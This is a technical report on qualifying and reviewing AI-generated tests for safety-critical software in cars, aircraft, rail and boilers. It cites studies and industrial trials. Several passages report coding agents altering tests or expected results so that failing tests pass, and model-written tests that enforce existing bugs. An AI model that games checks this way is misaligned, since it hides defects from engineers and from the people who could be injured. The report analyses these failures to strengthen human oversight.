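Coding agents often repair the program when a test fails. If the brake maker let the model do this, the tool could become far harder to qualify, because its output would become part of the product. It would move to T3 in industry and rail, and to criterion 1 in aviation, which means TQL-1 at level A unless people verified its changes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a rule that would prevent this, under which an AI system that verifies software may demonstrate a defect but must not fix it.

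### NVIDIA's requirements reviewer

*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) probably gives the most detailed public example of a car-industry company classifying its own generative AI tool. In these slides, dated 10 June 2026, two NVIDIA engineers describe a tool that checks whether software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles, are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down from higher-level ones. The tool does not write tests.

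The engineers argue that people cannot do all of this by hand. Thousands of documents and other work products yield tens of millions of pairs to check for conflicts, and the engineers estimate that comparing them all would take tens of thousands of engineering days.

Di Miscio and Saracino's tool may flag a requirement but not edit it, and a person decides what to do about each finding. They chose an AI reviewer as the first use of generative AI because it cannot write errors into the requirements. They would introduce AI that generates work products later, with AI reviewers checking its output and people supervising both.

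The engineers divide the tool's operation into eight phases so they can trace how an error in each could reach the output. Five phases are deterministic, including retrieving the requirements and storing the results. Two are partly deterministic, and in the remaining one, language-model agents do most of the work. A false alarm could mislead an engineer into making a bad change, and a missed defect could go unnoticed until late in development, when it is expensive to fix and may affect safety.

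The engineers tune the tool for high recall, so that it catches as many real defects as possible but also raises more false alarms. Having several models vote and adjusting the prompts should remove some of these. The engineers accept the rest because an unnecessary second look at a requirement takes little effort. This is sensible up to a point, but people who see too many false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously.

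NVIDIA's engineers rate the tool TI2 because it can influence safety-related requirements, even though it cannot change them. They rate error detection TD1, citing the tool's design, checks on its input and output, restrictions on how people use it, and later development activities. They expect these ratings to result in TCL1, so the tool would need no qualification. They also give the tool the lower-risk rating on a separate scale for AI use because its effect on safety is indirect.

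This is the company's own expected rating. The slides report neither confirmation by an independent assessor nor a measured miss rate to support TD1. According to the slides, the tool's output may support the case that the requirements are adequate, but it must never be the only evidence. The company argues that people reviewed the requirements with the tool's help.

The TD1 rating depends on this restriction. Engineers who read every requirement before looking at the tool's flags have a chance of catching what it missed, but they lose that chance if they read only the flagged requirements, even though the tool has not changed. The slides list automation bias and complacency among the risks, so the engineers are aware of the problem.

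A test generator needs stronger evidence that it works than NVIDIA's tool does. NVIDIA's tool adds a check to work people have already done, so if it misses something, the company is no worse off than before, as long as people keep reviewing as carefully. A generator takes over work people used to do, and the review is often the first time a person considers what the expected result should be.

### How good does the review have to be?

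For a tool that can hide defects, the reliability of the classification depends on the share of faulty tests that reviewers catch. Suppose the model writes 2,000 tests and 3 percent are faulty. Reviewers who catch 95 percent of the 60 faulty tests leave 3 in the suite, while reviewers who catch half leave 30. Both teams could truthfully say that an engineer had reviewed every test, and both might claim TD1.

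ISO 26262 does not give a percentage for "high" confidence, so the company has to justify its rating. A signed review record proves only that somebody opened the test, so it can't establish that they would have noticed a wrong number. A better argument would include the share of deliberately planted faulty tests that the company's own reviewers caught.

The rating can also go out of date. A team might classify its generator when the model writes 20 tests a week and an engineer spends ten minutes on each. A year later, the model writes 400 a week and the same engineer spends thirty seconds on each. The tool and the form are unchanged, but TD1 is no longer credible. The team should record the workload on which the rating depends and reclassify the tool if that workload changes.

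Other checks can support the rating if they don't share the generator's mistakes. If one model writes both the brake code and its tests, it may misread the requirement the same way twice. Sion and April studied a related problem, in which a coding agent's own tests leave gaps. They planted 46 faults in three software services and found that a model without access to the agent's conversation or tests detected more of them than the agent's own tests did. Using a model from another provider did not improve detection further. The second model occasionally wrote faulty tests, so people would still have to check its work. These were ordinary services, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

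Some companies may claim TD1 because they believe that every tool has to reach TCL1. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 compliance should all EDA tools be TCL1* calls this a misconception, since a company may use a TCL2 or TCL3 tool if it qualifies the tool first. Qualification is a normal, if tedious, option for a compiler, but it is not clear that anyone can qualify a language model.

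### Can a language model be qualified?

At least two presentations to safety engineers suggest that AI tools cannot currently be qualified. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, states that qualification under DO-330 is "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells an AI product for checking development work, and recommends tracing every AI-generated item and recording whether somebody has reviewed it. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, concludes that a person must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. The slides give only brief reasons, but several separate arguments could support this view.

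The most common concern is that language models are non-deterministic. They usually choose each word partly at random, so the same requirement can produce a good test on one run and a faulty one on the next. ELISA considers this a poor fit for a process that depends on predictability. Under DO-330, applicants are expected to explain how they ensure that a tool is deterministic.

Variation in a model's output is less of an obstacle than it seems. A team that runs its own model can turn off random sampling and get nearly the same output each time. It can also generate a test once, store it and rerun the same copy. *Automated Test Suite Enhancement Using Large Language Models with Few-shot Prompting* (2026) argues that variation can help a model reach unusual cases. That argument concerns ordinary software and depends on validating the results, so it supports using the model with review rather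 than qualifying it.

Making the model repeatable does not make it correct. A deterministic model could write the 250-millisecond test every time, and a slight rewording of the requirement could still change its output. Seres gives the example of a generated temperature-sensor test that gets its expected result by calling the function under test. It compares the function with itself, so it can never fail.

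Version changes are a stronger objection. EL-Sayed and AbsInt both note that IEC 61508 requires each new version of a support tool to be qualified. In aviation, the FAA expects a change impact analysis when a qualified tool or its operating environment changes. Compiler developers can list what they changed and retest those parts. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour anywhere, so the team would probably have to repeat the whole validation. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the team may not even know that it has changed.

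A team can answer most of this objection by using a fixed local model. The team downloads the model, stores an exact copy and records the prompt, settings and supporting software, so nothing changes until the team decides to change it. The drawback is that, as better models appear, the team must either keep using the older one or validate a newer one.

Even then, the team has to show that the model works. For a coverage tool, the team can specify the right answer exactly and test a manageable number of cases. A claim that the model writes a correct test for any braking requirement is much harder to validate, because requirements vary endlessly and success on one is weak evidence of success on the next. The 2021 driving-system study could validate its tool on a subset of cases partly because conventional verification tools follow fixed rules.

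A statistical argument is possible, but expensive. EL-Sayed uses a standard formula to show that software must run for about 3 million hours without failure to support a claim of one failure per million hours with 95 percent confidence. The same reasoning applies to generated tests. If a fraction *p* of them is faulty, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is about *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. To claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests are faulty, the team would need a sample of about 3,000 with no faults. If it found one, it would need about 4,700. The sample would have to resemble the requirements on which the team planned to use the model, and people would have to check every test in it reliably. After a model update, the count would start again. (The rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, not a figure from a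 standard.)

The best argument for qualification is that it does not require the tool to be perfect. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C as requiring confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces. People also write faulty tests, and Pothon notes that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automation because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. But if the company drops the review, the tool's tests should be compared with tests that one engineer wrote and a second checked, which is a considerably higher standard than one engineer working alone.

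The claim that language models cannot be qualified is reasonable for a general-purpose model on a supplier's servers. It is also reasonable at the higher TQLs, which require knowledge of the tool's design that nobody can currently give for a large neural network. But it is too broad to cover every case, because a fixed local model that writes one narrow kind of test might reach TQL-5 or pass validation under ISO 26262. Producing the evidence could easily take more work than the review the tool was meant to replace, and no company appears to have published such a qualification.

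The standards may soon address the problem directly. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) reports that the draft ISO 22440 standard has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until such rules are final, a company using a language model to write safety tests will usually find it easier to keep the review and show that it works.

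## Choosing which decisions stay with people

A company that keeps people in the process still has to decide what those people do. An engineer can read every generated test, approve only a plan of what to test, or watch an agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The time required ranges from hundreds of hours to a few, and the faster arrangements leave most tests unread.

### Four ways to divide the work

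In the most cautious arrangement, an engineer writes each test and a model comments on it. A comment might point out that nobody has tested the pump alarm with air in the line and high pressure together. The engineer sees the requirement, the test and the comments, and can ignore any comment, so a bad one does no harm unless the engineer acts on it.

In test-by-test approval, the model drafts the tests and an engineer accepts, edits or rejects each one. The engineer sees the draft beside the requirement and can stop a faulty test before it enters the suite, but will find it harder to notice when the model has left out a test.

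Another option is for the engineer to approve a list of test goals, have the model turn them into tests, and read a sample of those tests. A goal for the pump might be that an alarm sounds if there is air in the line during infusion. Gaps are easier to spot in a short list of goals than in thousands of lines of test code, and the engineer can correct a wrong goal before any test is written. But nobody reads the tests outside the sample before they enter the suite.

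At the lowest level of human control, an agent plans, writes, runs and repairs the tests while an engineer monitors it. The engineer sees a log, running totals and any warnings, and can pause the agent or discard its work. Monitoring catches an agent that crashes or deletes half the suite. It is unlikely to catch a wrong expected value, because the test passes and nothing unusual appears in the log.

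The German research institute Fraunhofer IESE estimates that writing a test case by hand takes 5 to 10 minutes. Nobody seems to have published a measured time for reviewing a generated test case, so the estimate below assumes three minutes. It also assumes that there are 500 requirements with four tests each, that 3 percent of the tests are faulty, and that correcting a test takes as long as writing one.

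| Arrangement | Work for 2,000 tests | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Person writes, AI comments | 2,000 tests at 5–10 minutes; 500 comments at 2 minutes | 183–350 |
| Person approves each test | 2,000 reviews at 3 minutes; 60 corrections at 5–10 minutes | 105–110 |
| Person approves goals and samples | Goals for 500 requirements at 3 minutes each; 200 sampled tests at 3 minutes | About 35 |
| Person monitors an agent | One hour a day for ten working days | 10 |

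The result for test-by-test approval depends almost entirely on how long each review takes. At 30 seconds per test, the reviews would take 17 hours. At 10 minutes, they would take 333 hours, as long as writing the tests by hand at the slower rate. Monitoring averages 18 seconds per test, so it can't include reading each one.

Checking a random sample of tests will usually reveal a bad batch, but it leaves most of the faulty tests uncorrected. With 60 faulty tests among 2,000, a random sample of 200 would contain about six, and the chance of it containing none is roughly 1 in 500. If the engineer corrected only those six, 54 would remain. With just ten faulty tests, the sample would miss all of them about a third of the time. A team that samples therefore needs a rule for what to do after finding a faulty test, such as reading every test for the same group of requirements.

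With 1,800 tests unread, a company working under DO-178C or ISO 26262 would probably also have to qualify the tool.

### Matching the arrangement to the risk

A company can use different arrangements for different tests. For example, it could approve each test of the pump's alarm individually and review only a sample of the tests of its screen brightness. Two recent classification schemes could help it decide which tests need individual approval.

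In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for an automotive engineering congress, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by autonomy, impact and observability. They call this the IAO taxonomy in an extended version of the paper. Autonomy is how much the model does by itself, impact is what its use could lead to, and observability is roughly how easily people can examine what it has produced. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) propose a similar framework that uses only autonomy and impact. Their autonomy scale runs from supportive assistance to fully automated decisions.

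Observability is a useful addition for testing tools because it separates a generator, whose tests people can read, from a selection tool, whose skipped tests leave no result to examine. Some generated tests are also harder to check than others. An engineer can check at a glance a line that expects full brake pressure within 150 milliseconds, but may need an hour to check an expected value that comes from a long numerical calculation. On this reasoning, the second test needs either more review time or a separate way of obtaining the answer.

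Thomas and Wagner also examine the psychology of trust in these tools, and warn against both relying on them too much and rejecting them without good reason. Their taxonomy organises the decision, but they offer it as an analysis with guidelines and do not claim to have measured whether teams that use it miss fewer faulty tests.

### Two proposed workflows

In *Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Testing for Safety-Critical Software*, Xue and Wang (2025) of Beihang University in Beijing argue that AI testing tools usually fail to account for how testers think and what they know, which can amplify their biases. Their proposed framework has three layers: a model of the human factors, an AI core that does the testing, and an interactive feedback loop between the tool and the tester. Work passes through a cycle of "suggestion-challenge-refinement-relearning". For the pump, the tool might suggest a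 test that expects no alarm, the tester might challenge it, and the tool would then correct the test and learn from the exchange.

The challenge step is the most promising part because it has the tester raise objections instead of signing off. The relearning step is more problematic because a tool that learns from each correction keeps changing, so any evidence the company has gathered about it soon applies to an older version. The tool could also learn a tester's mistakes.

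There is very little evidence that the framework works. It appeared in a two-page workshop paper. In the abstract, Xue and Wang write that "preliminary applications show promising potential", but they name no product, give no figures, and report no comparison between testers who used the framework and testers who did not.

The other workflow is for space and aviation software and focuses on tracking what the AI has made. Peter Seres, head of product development at Astra Labs, presented it on 23 September 2025 at the European Space Agency's Software Product Assurance Conference in Noordwijk, the Netherlands. Seres notes that engineers may already be using language models to write requirements, code, tests and documents, and that once these files are in the project, nobody can tell which ones a person wrote. An unqualified tool's output can then reach the product without the check that the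 standard assumes somebody has made.

He proposes recording where each AI-made item came from and whether somebody has reviewed it. A generated brake test might carry the name of the model, a link to the requirement and the status "unreviewed". The release process could then refuse any test with that status. For this to work, the status would have to return to "unreviewed" whenever the test or its requirement changed. Otherwise, a two-year-old approval could cover a test that nobody has read in its present form.

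Seres also wants companies to declare their use of language models in the software product assurance plan, which sets out how a space project will control software quality. He recommends using separate models for specific tasks, verifying each for its own use, and giving them checked input data instead of "a giant context" in which a model loses track of important details. He claims that continuous checking of the engineering data makes up for the extra reviews, but his slides contain no evaluation.

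Tracking can't show how carefully somebody reviewed a test, but without it a company could not even establish which tests needed reviewing.

### Generated tests in industrial trials

Studies of companies and institutes generating tests from requirements mostly report that the tools save time. At Bosch, Milchevski, Frank and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for writing automotive system test specifications. It works through intermediate steps, as a test developer would, and reduced effort by 30 to 40 percent in their user study. Bagari, Prajapati and colleagues (2025), in *Use of LLM for Testcase Automation in Automotive Industry*, report a reduction of about 67 percent compared with manual writing.

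These savings can come from good drafts or from careless approval. Measuring effort alone is not enough to tell which, because an engineer who approves everything without reading it will also show a large reduction in effort.

Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026) measure quality as well as time in *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*. Their tool uses three language models to turn regulations into formal if-then rules, then generates tests from those rules. On financial regulations, generation and review together took 2.5 hours, compared with 5.7 hours to two weeks for the alternatives. The tests averaged 91.7 percent on a measure that combines the share of tests that were right with the share of necessary tests the tool found. The averages were 92.7 percent for automotive rules and 87.2 percent for power.

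Unlike the arrangements above, their tool sends experts only the requirements that it cannot make consistent or testable. Fewer than 5 percent of requirements needed manual intervention. This saves experts a lot of reading, but it relies on the tool detecting which requirements it has failed to handle. If it misread 150 milliseconds as 250, the rule would still be consistent and no expert would see it.

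The Japanese testing company Veriserve works at an earlier stage. *Generating High-Level Test Cases from Requirements using LLM* (Masuda, Kouzawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for generating test cases in ordinary language from requirement documents, which testers currently do by hand. According to Xue, Chen and Zhang, the method works out testing strategies before it generates the cases. An engineer can judge high-level cases like these without reading code, so they would suit an arrangement in which people approve the goals.

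Fraunhofer IESE's generator is closer to safety work. It uses a prompt based on ISO 26262 to generate test cases from a list of requirements for a lane-keeping assistant, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. A program then checks whether each case has the attributes that ISO 26262 and the testing standard ISO 29119 call for, and can trigger a new version if any are missing. A test engineer reviews the result, concentrating on unusual cases.

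The automatic check mainly covers form. A test can be clearly worded, with well-defined inputs and every required field, and still specify the wrong expected result. Fraunhofer IESE also suggests comparing generated cases with human-written ones, but a company can do this only where people have already written some. The institute compared the reliability of five models using questions on arithmetic, business ethics and law, which reveal little about their ability to test a steering system. It planned to run the generated tests later and gives no figure for how many were faulty.

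In *System Test Case Design from Requirements Specifications (2024)*, the researchers classified 87.7 percent of the test cases generated by an older version of ChatGPT as valid, and most of the others as not applicable to the system. At that rate, reviewers of 2,000 tests would have to reject about 250. That number may not include every faulty test, because a valid test condition can still come with a wrong expected result.

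Results from one company may not transfer to another. Orimoloye and Reza note that most industrial studies publish totals without the underlying requirements or tests, so nobody else can check how hard the task was. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 scored 90 percent and a much smaller model, Mistral-7B, scored 20 percent on the same satellite requirements. A pump maker would learn more from a trial on a hundred of its own requirements than from these percentages.

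### What the standards mean by independence

All these arrangements depend on the person or tool checking the software without repeating the programmer's mistake. Safety standards are meant to ensure this through independence, which broadly means that people do not verify their own work.

Under DO-178C, a verification activity is independent if somebody other than the developer of the item performs it. Where the standard requires independence in testing detailed requirements, the person who writes the test cases for a requirement should not be the one who wrote the code for it. The number of objectives that require independence rises with the software level. Rapita Systems counts 5 of 26 at level D, 8 of 62 at level C, 21 of 69 at level B and 33 of 71 at level A.

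The same idea applies to tools. EUROCAE, which publishes the European versions of these aviation standards, says that whoever writes the test cases for a tool at the two strictest qualification levels should not have developed that tool.

EN 50716, the rail standard, divides the work among roles such as implementer, tester, verifier and validator, and limits which of these one person may hold, with stricter limits at higher SILs. ISO 26262 sets levels of independence mainly for its confirmation measures, which are reviews, audits and assessments of the safety work. Depending on the ASIL, these may have to be done by a different person, a different team, or a different department or company. Its requirements for unit testing deal more with methods and coverage than with who writes the tests.

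These rules are about people and organisations. Suppose one engineer asks a language model to write the brake code, and a colleague asks the same model to write the tests. Two people did the work, so the company may be able to show the separation that the rules require. But if neither engineer worked out the 150-millisecond limit for themselves, the limit in both the code and the tests came from the same model.

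DO-178C allows a tool to perform a check equivalent to a person's, but a company that treated the AI model as that tool would have to qualify it. Otherwise, the engineer who reviews the tests has to provide the independent check. That engineer should not have written the code or prompted a model to write it, and needs to start the review from the requirement.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

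Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well models test code after writing it. They had five models write solutions to short Python tasks, kept those whose faults were hardest to expose, and then asked for tests. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, its tests detected about 14 percent of the faults. Starting a new conversation with only the task description raised this to 25 percent. The gap appeared in all five models.

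Seeing faulty code can make a model's tests worse at detecting faults, even when the model has no memory of writing the code. In another experiment, every test request began a new conversation, and adding the faulty code to the task description lowered detection by an average of 13.2 percentage points. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered detection by only another 1.9 points, which suggests that the description added little once the code was present. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question and correct its own tests, did not remove the effect.

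Line coverage did not reveal the gap between the 14 percent and 25 percent workflows, because the tests in both ran more than 95 percent of the lines for every model. The researchers could not explain the gap by the number of tests either, and suspect that the expected results were at fault. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate (2026)* gives an example in which a model mistook a program's faulty behaviour for intended behaviour and wrote an assertion requiring it.

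The tasks were much smaller than a brake controller, and the models were mostly their makers' smaller, cheaper ones. A stronger model might do better in both workflows. The faults were also deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the percentages look worse than they would on a typical mixture. The comparison between the two workflows is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

But even tests written without access to the code missed three-quarters of these faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs (2026)* also found a similar limit for model-written code. The researchers gave models an explicit description of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults, but the resulting tests detected at most about 30 percent of them. Since the models already had the right inputs, much of the remaining difficulty must have been in stating the correct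 expected result, known as the oracle. The researchers conclude that people still need to validate the oracle.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using a second model helps only if the two models tend to fail in different places. Most of the direct evidence concerns programs rather than tests, but it is still relevant because a model that misreads a requirement when writing code could make the same mistake when writing a test's expected result.

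In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch decision program and found that the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several vendors. They took 48 programs that had passed 200 initial tests and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

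Many of these failures came from the same geometry error. The program had to find the smallest circle enclosing three points, but agents from different vendors computed the circle passing through all three, which is often but not always the same. A test generator that made this error would have computed the same wrong answer and passed the faulty programs.

Ron and colleagues are fairly optimistic about combining programs. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and voting easily removes an outlier like that. Voting did little about the shared mistake, and at the 95th percentile failures fell only from 429 to 419.

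Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. About 66 percent of program pairs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The share was 72 percent for tests at the edges of the permitted input, which safety requirements often concern. Voting among five programs from a single model achieved 24 percent of the reliability gain calculated for independent failures, and voting among five from a mix of models achieved 44 percent. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

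It isn't clear whether better models will solve this. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. But on general question sets, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same wrong answer. Some pairs with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to nearly every question that both got wrong. A company that wants to rely on two models making different mistakes would have to measure how often they do so on its own kind of requirement, and measure again when either model changed.

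In any plan where one AI checks another, including the "Human-over-AI-over-AI" governance that Di Miscio and Saracino want to introduce at NVIDIA, the checking model will catch some errors, but a company cannot assume that the two models err independently. If each model missed 10 percent of defects, the pair would miss 1 percent if their misses were independent, but 10 percent if they always missed the same defects.

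### Restoring some independence

The remedy with the best evidence, which also takes the least effort, is to have the model write tests from the requirements without access to the code. This means starting a new conversation, withholding the source files, and providing, besides the requirements, only the names and data types the tests need to run. This seems to help even when the requirements are imperfect. When Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately weakened the task descriptions in three ways, tests written from them still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written with access to the code.

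A team may have to show the model some code later, for instance when MC/DC requires a condition that no test has exercised. The model can then suggest an input that reaches the condition, but the expected result should still come from the requirement. If no requirement covers the case, the team has probably found either a missing requirement or code that should not be there, and a person needs to decide which.

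Using a different model is worthwhile if it costs little. In Nogueira and colleagues' results, it gave partial protection, and some pairs of models shared far fewer failures than others, so the choice of models matters. But in Sion and April's experiment, switching provider added nothing once the second model could not see the coding agent's conversation and tests. A different model that can read the first model's code may be less independent than another instance of the first model that cannot.

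Neither remedy helps if the requirement is easy to misread and both models misread it. To guard against this, an engineer has to work out the expected result from the requirement and write it as the test's oracle. The model can supply the rest of the test, such as the set-up code and the many inputs that should lead to the same result. For the brake, the engineer would write "full pressure within 150 milliseconds" once, and the model could apply it at different speeds, temperatures and loads.

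If each of the 500 requirements took five minutes, writing the oracles would take about 42 hours. That is less than half the time needed to review all 2,000 tests, although a person or a tool would still have to check that the model had copied each oracle correctly. People misread requirements too, as Knight and Leveson's programmers showed, but an engineer who finds one unclear can ask its author what it means. A company that cannot do this for the whole product could do it for the requirements whose failure would injure someone.

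## Checking generated tests by machine before review

Some generated tests aren't worth reviewing because they fail at random, repeat an existing test or don't compile. A program can remove most of these before an engineer sees them. It makes sense to run the quick checks first: whether the test compiles, passes every time, traces to a requirement, adds coverage and detects planted defects. None of these checks compares the expected result with the requirement, so a test with the wrong expected result can pass all five.

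### Two tests of a boiler trip

A trip function shuts equipment down when a measurement becomes unsafe. Suppose a boiler's burner must shut off when the water level is below 200 millimetres, but the programmer writes "at or below 200". The sensor reports whole millimetres, so the mistake matters only at a reading of exactly 200, when the code shuts the burner off needlessly. If the requirement were "at or below 200" and the programmer wrote "below 200", the burner would keep running at 200 with too little water.

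The existing suite has one test of this function, which sets the level to 300 and checks that the burner stays on. A language model reads the code and adds Test A, which sets the level to 200 and checks that the burner shuts off. Test B also sets the level to 200 but takes its expected result from the requirement, so it checks that the burner stays on.

| Check | Test A (wrong): burner off at 200 | Test B (right): burner on at 200 |
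|---|---|---|
| Compiles | Yes | Yes |
| Passes five times in a row | Yes | No, so the tool discards it |
| Names a requirement | Yes | Not reached |
| Adds coverage | Yes, it is the first test to run the shut-off line | Not reached |
| Detects a planted defect | Yes | Not reached |

The checks keep Test A, even though its expected result is wrong, and discard Test B, which is correct. Some generators make this worse by sending each failing test back to the model for repair. The easiest way to make Test B pass is to change its expected result, which turns it into Test A.

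### What each check cannot show

Compiling shows that the test is valid code and that the functions it calls exist, but many bad tests still compile. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had a model write tests for three open-source Python projects. Of the 4,763 tests that failed on both a faulty and a correct version of the code, only 5 percent failed to load, and the rest failed when run.

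Repeated runs catch flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others although nothing has changed. Meta's TestGen-LLM keeps a test only if it passes five runs out of five (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*). A test that fails one run in ten would still get through 59 percent of the time. The bigger limitation is that a failure does not show whether the test or the code is wrong. Alshahwan and colleagues acknowledge that a failing test may have found a fault, but their tool discards it because a wrong assertion is the more likely cause and they wanted the process to run without people.

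A traceability check confirms that each test names a requirement and that each requirement has a test. The second part is more useful because it finds untested requirements. Orimoloye and Reza cite work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that used machine learning to link requirements to tests, although they note that such systems are usually custom-built. A link records only what a test is supposed to check, so a test can pass the traceability check while contradicting the requirement it names.

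A test can increase coverage by running new code without verifying anything. In TestGen-LLM's first trial with Instagram engineers, one test passed every filter even though it contained no assertion. The model had left a "TODO" comment where the assertion should go, and the test added coverage by calling an untested function. The reviewing engineer rejected it, but a program could have done so too, since checking whether a test contains an assertion is easy.

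Running tests against planted defects is the most demanding of the five checks, but Test A passes it, as the faulty pump test did earlier, because the mutation tool counts the corrected program as a detected defect. This check shows whether a test will detect a later change, but not whether the present code is right.

### Checking the oracle against the requirement

To catch the error in Test A, a person or program has to work out the expected result without using the code. If an engineer has already written the requirement as a formula, such as "burner off if level < 200", a program can evaluate it at the test's input. At 200 the formula gives "burner on", but Test A expects "burner off". This method works well for thresholds, time limits and logic tables, but not for a requirement that the display be easy to read.

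For requirements written in ordinary language, a team could adapt a method from *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. To keep faulty code from biasing their experiment, the researchers removed the oracle from each generated test, kept the inputs, and had a model write a new oracle from the written description. A team could instead compare the new oracle with the original and send an engineer every test on which the two disagree. This would flag Test A unless the model misread "below". Agreement would not prove that an oracle is right, because models often make the same mistakes.

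*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also concludes that teams should check expected outputs against specifications or with developers, as well as checking that the tests compile and run.

### How often oracles copy the code

Researchers first documented the problem on older models. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reports that a model was worse at recognising correct assertions when the code it saw was buggy. The model rejected one assertion because the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code. Mathews and Nagappan argued in the same year that faulty code can make its own faults harder to detect.

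Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured the effect in 11 models, mostly from 2025, on 318 Java methods with real bugs that had since been corrected. They ran every generated test on the buggy and corrected versions of the code. A test that passed only on the buggy version had copied the bug, and one that passed only on the corrected version had detected it.

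| What the model saw | Tests that copied the bug | Tests that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Buggy code and a description of its purpose | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| The description alone | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Corrected code | 0.5% | 8.5% |

Adding a description made little difference when the buggy code was still included. Removing the code helped, even though the same model had written the description from that code. A team with a proper requirement would presumably do better. The last row is only a benchmark, because nobody has the corrected code before finding the bug.

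Most of the other tests either could not distinguish the two versions or were wrong for some other reason, so copying is far from universal. But it may not disappear as models improve. Models that wrote a larger share of bug-detecting tests when given corrected code also tended to write a larger share of bug-copying tests when given buggy code, with a correlation of 0.72. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models that understand code better are also more easily misled by it. None of the 11 models is among today's strongest, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish how newer models will behave.

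Charoosaei and colleagues tested a setup closer to a working pipeline. They planted faults in 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries, and kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could expose when shown the correct code. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model, the faulty change and had it write a test, with up to six attempts to make the test pass. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed the fault.

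The pass filter then makes the set of tests worse. It removes every test that reveals the fault, because those tests fail on the faulty code. It also removes tests that are simply wrong but keeps every fault-enforcing test, so the fault-enforcing share of the remaining tests rises to 21 percent for SciPy, 11 percent for Qiskit and 29 percent for pandas.

Charoosaei and colleagues replayed later changes to each project and found that 83 to 91 percent of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end. An engineer who later corrected the boiler code would see Test A fail and might think the correction was wrong. The faults were artificial and the projects were not safety-critical, but the finding matches the previous section's result that models detected fewer faults after seeing faulty code.

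A company can run the same trial on its own generator, but it has to plant the defects before the model writes the tests. This shows whether the generator copies mistakes that are already there. Ordinary mutation testing plants defects afterwards, to show whether the tests will detect future changes.

### Keeping the tests that fail

The remedy for Test B is to keep it in a separate queue for someone to investigate. In the same experiment, 11 to 14 percent of the tests that failed on the faulty code found the planted fault, and the others were wrong. Every program in the experiment contained a fault, so the percentage would be lower on ordinary code. An engineer might therefore read ten or more failing tests to find one defect, which is tedious for a photo app but reasonable for software that trips a boiler.

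Developers have seen coding agents alter tests to make them pass, so an agent that writes code should not be able to edit the tests for that code.

### Three pipelines at Meta

Meta has published unusually detailed figures for its filters. The figures come from consumer software such as Instagram and WhatsApp, where a missed defect is unlikely to injure anyone and the tests mainly guard against regressions.

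TestGen-LLM, the earliest of the three, extends test classes (files of related tests) that people have already written. In a trial on 86 Instagram test classes, 75 percent got at least one new test that compiled, 57 percent got one that also passed reliably, and 25 percent got one that also added coverage. Single attempts succeeded much less often, with about 4 percent passing all the filters across three events in late 2023 where Meta's engineers focused on testing. The tool improved 196 of the 1,979 test classes it was applied to, and engineers accepted 73 percent of its recommendations.

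Its successor starts from planted defects (Foster, Harper and colleagues, *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, 2025). Engineers describe a kind of defect in plain text, and a model plants examples of it in the code (Meta, *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance*, 2025). Meta asked for privacy violations, but a boiler maker could ask for mistakes at trip thresholds. The tool then tries to write a test that passes on the original code and fails on the version with the planted defect.

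The tool processed 10,795 classes of product code and produced 9,095 altered versions that compiled and passed the existing tests. A model classified 4,660 of them as real changes in behaviour, and these led to 571 new tests. Engineers reviewed 191 of the new tests and accepted 140, again 73 percent.

A coverage filter would have discarded 277 of the 571 tests because they added no line coverage, even though each detected a defect that no existing test could. For example, a test at 199 millimetres runs the same lines as one at 100 but is much better at exposing a wrong threshold. It therefore works better for the tool to keep a test that passes either the coverage check or the planted-defect check than to require both.

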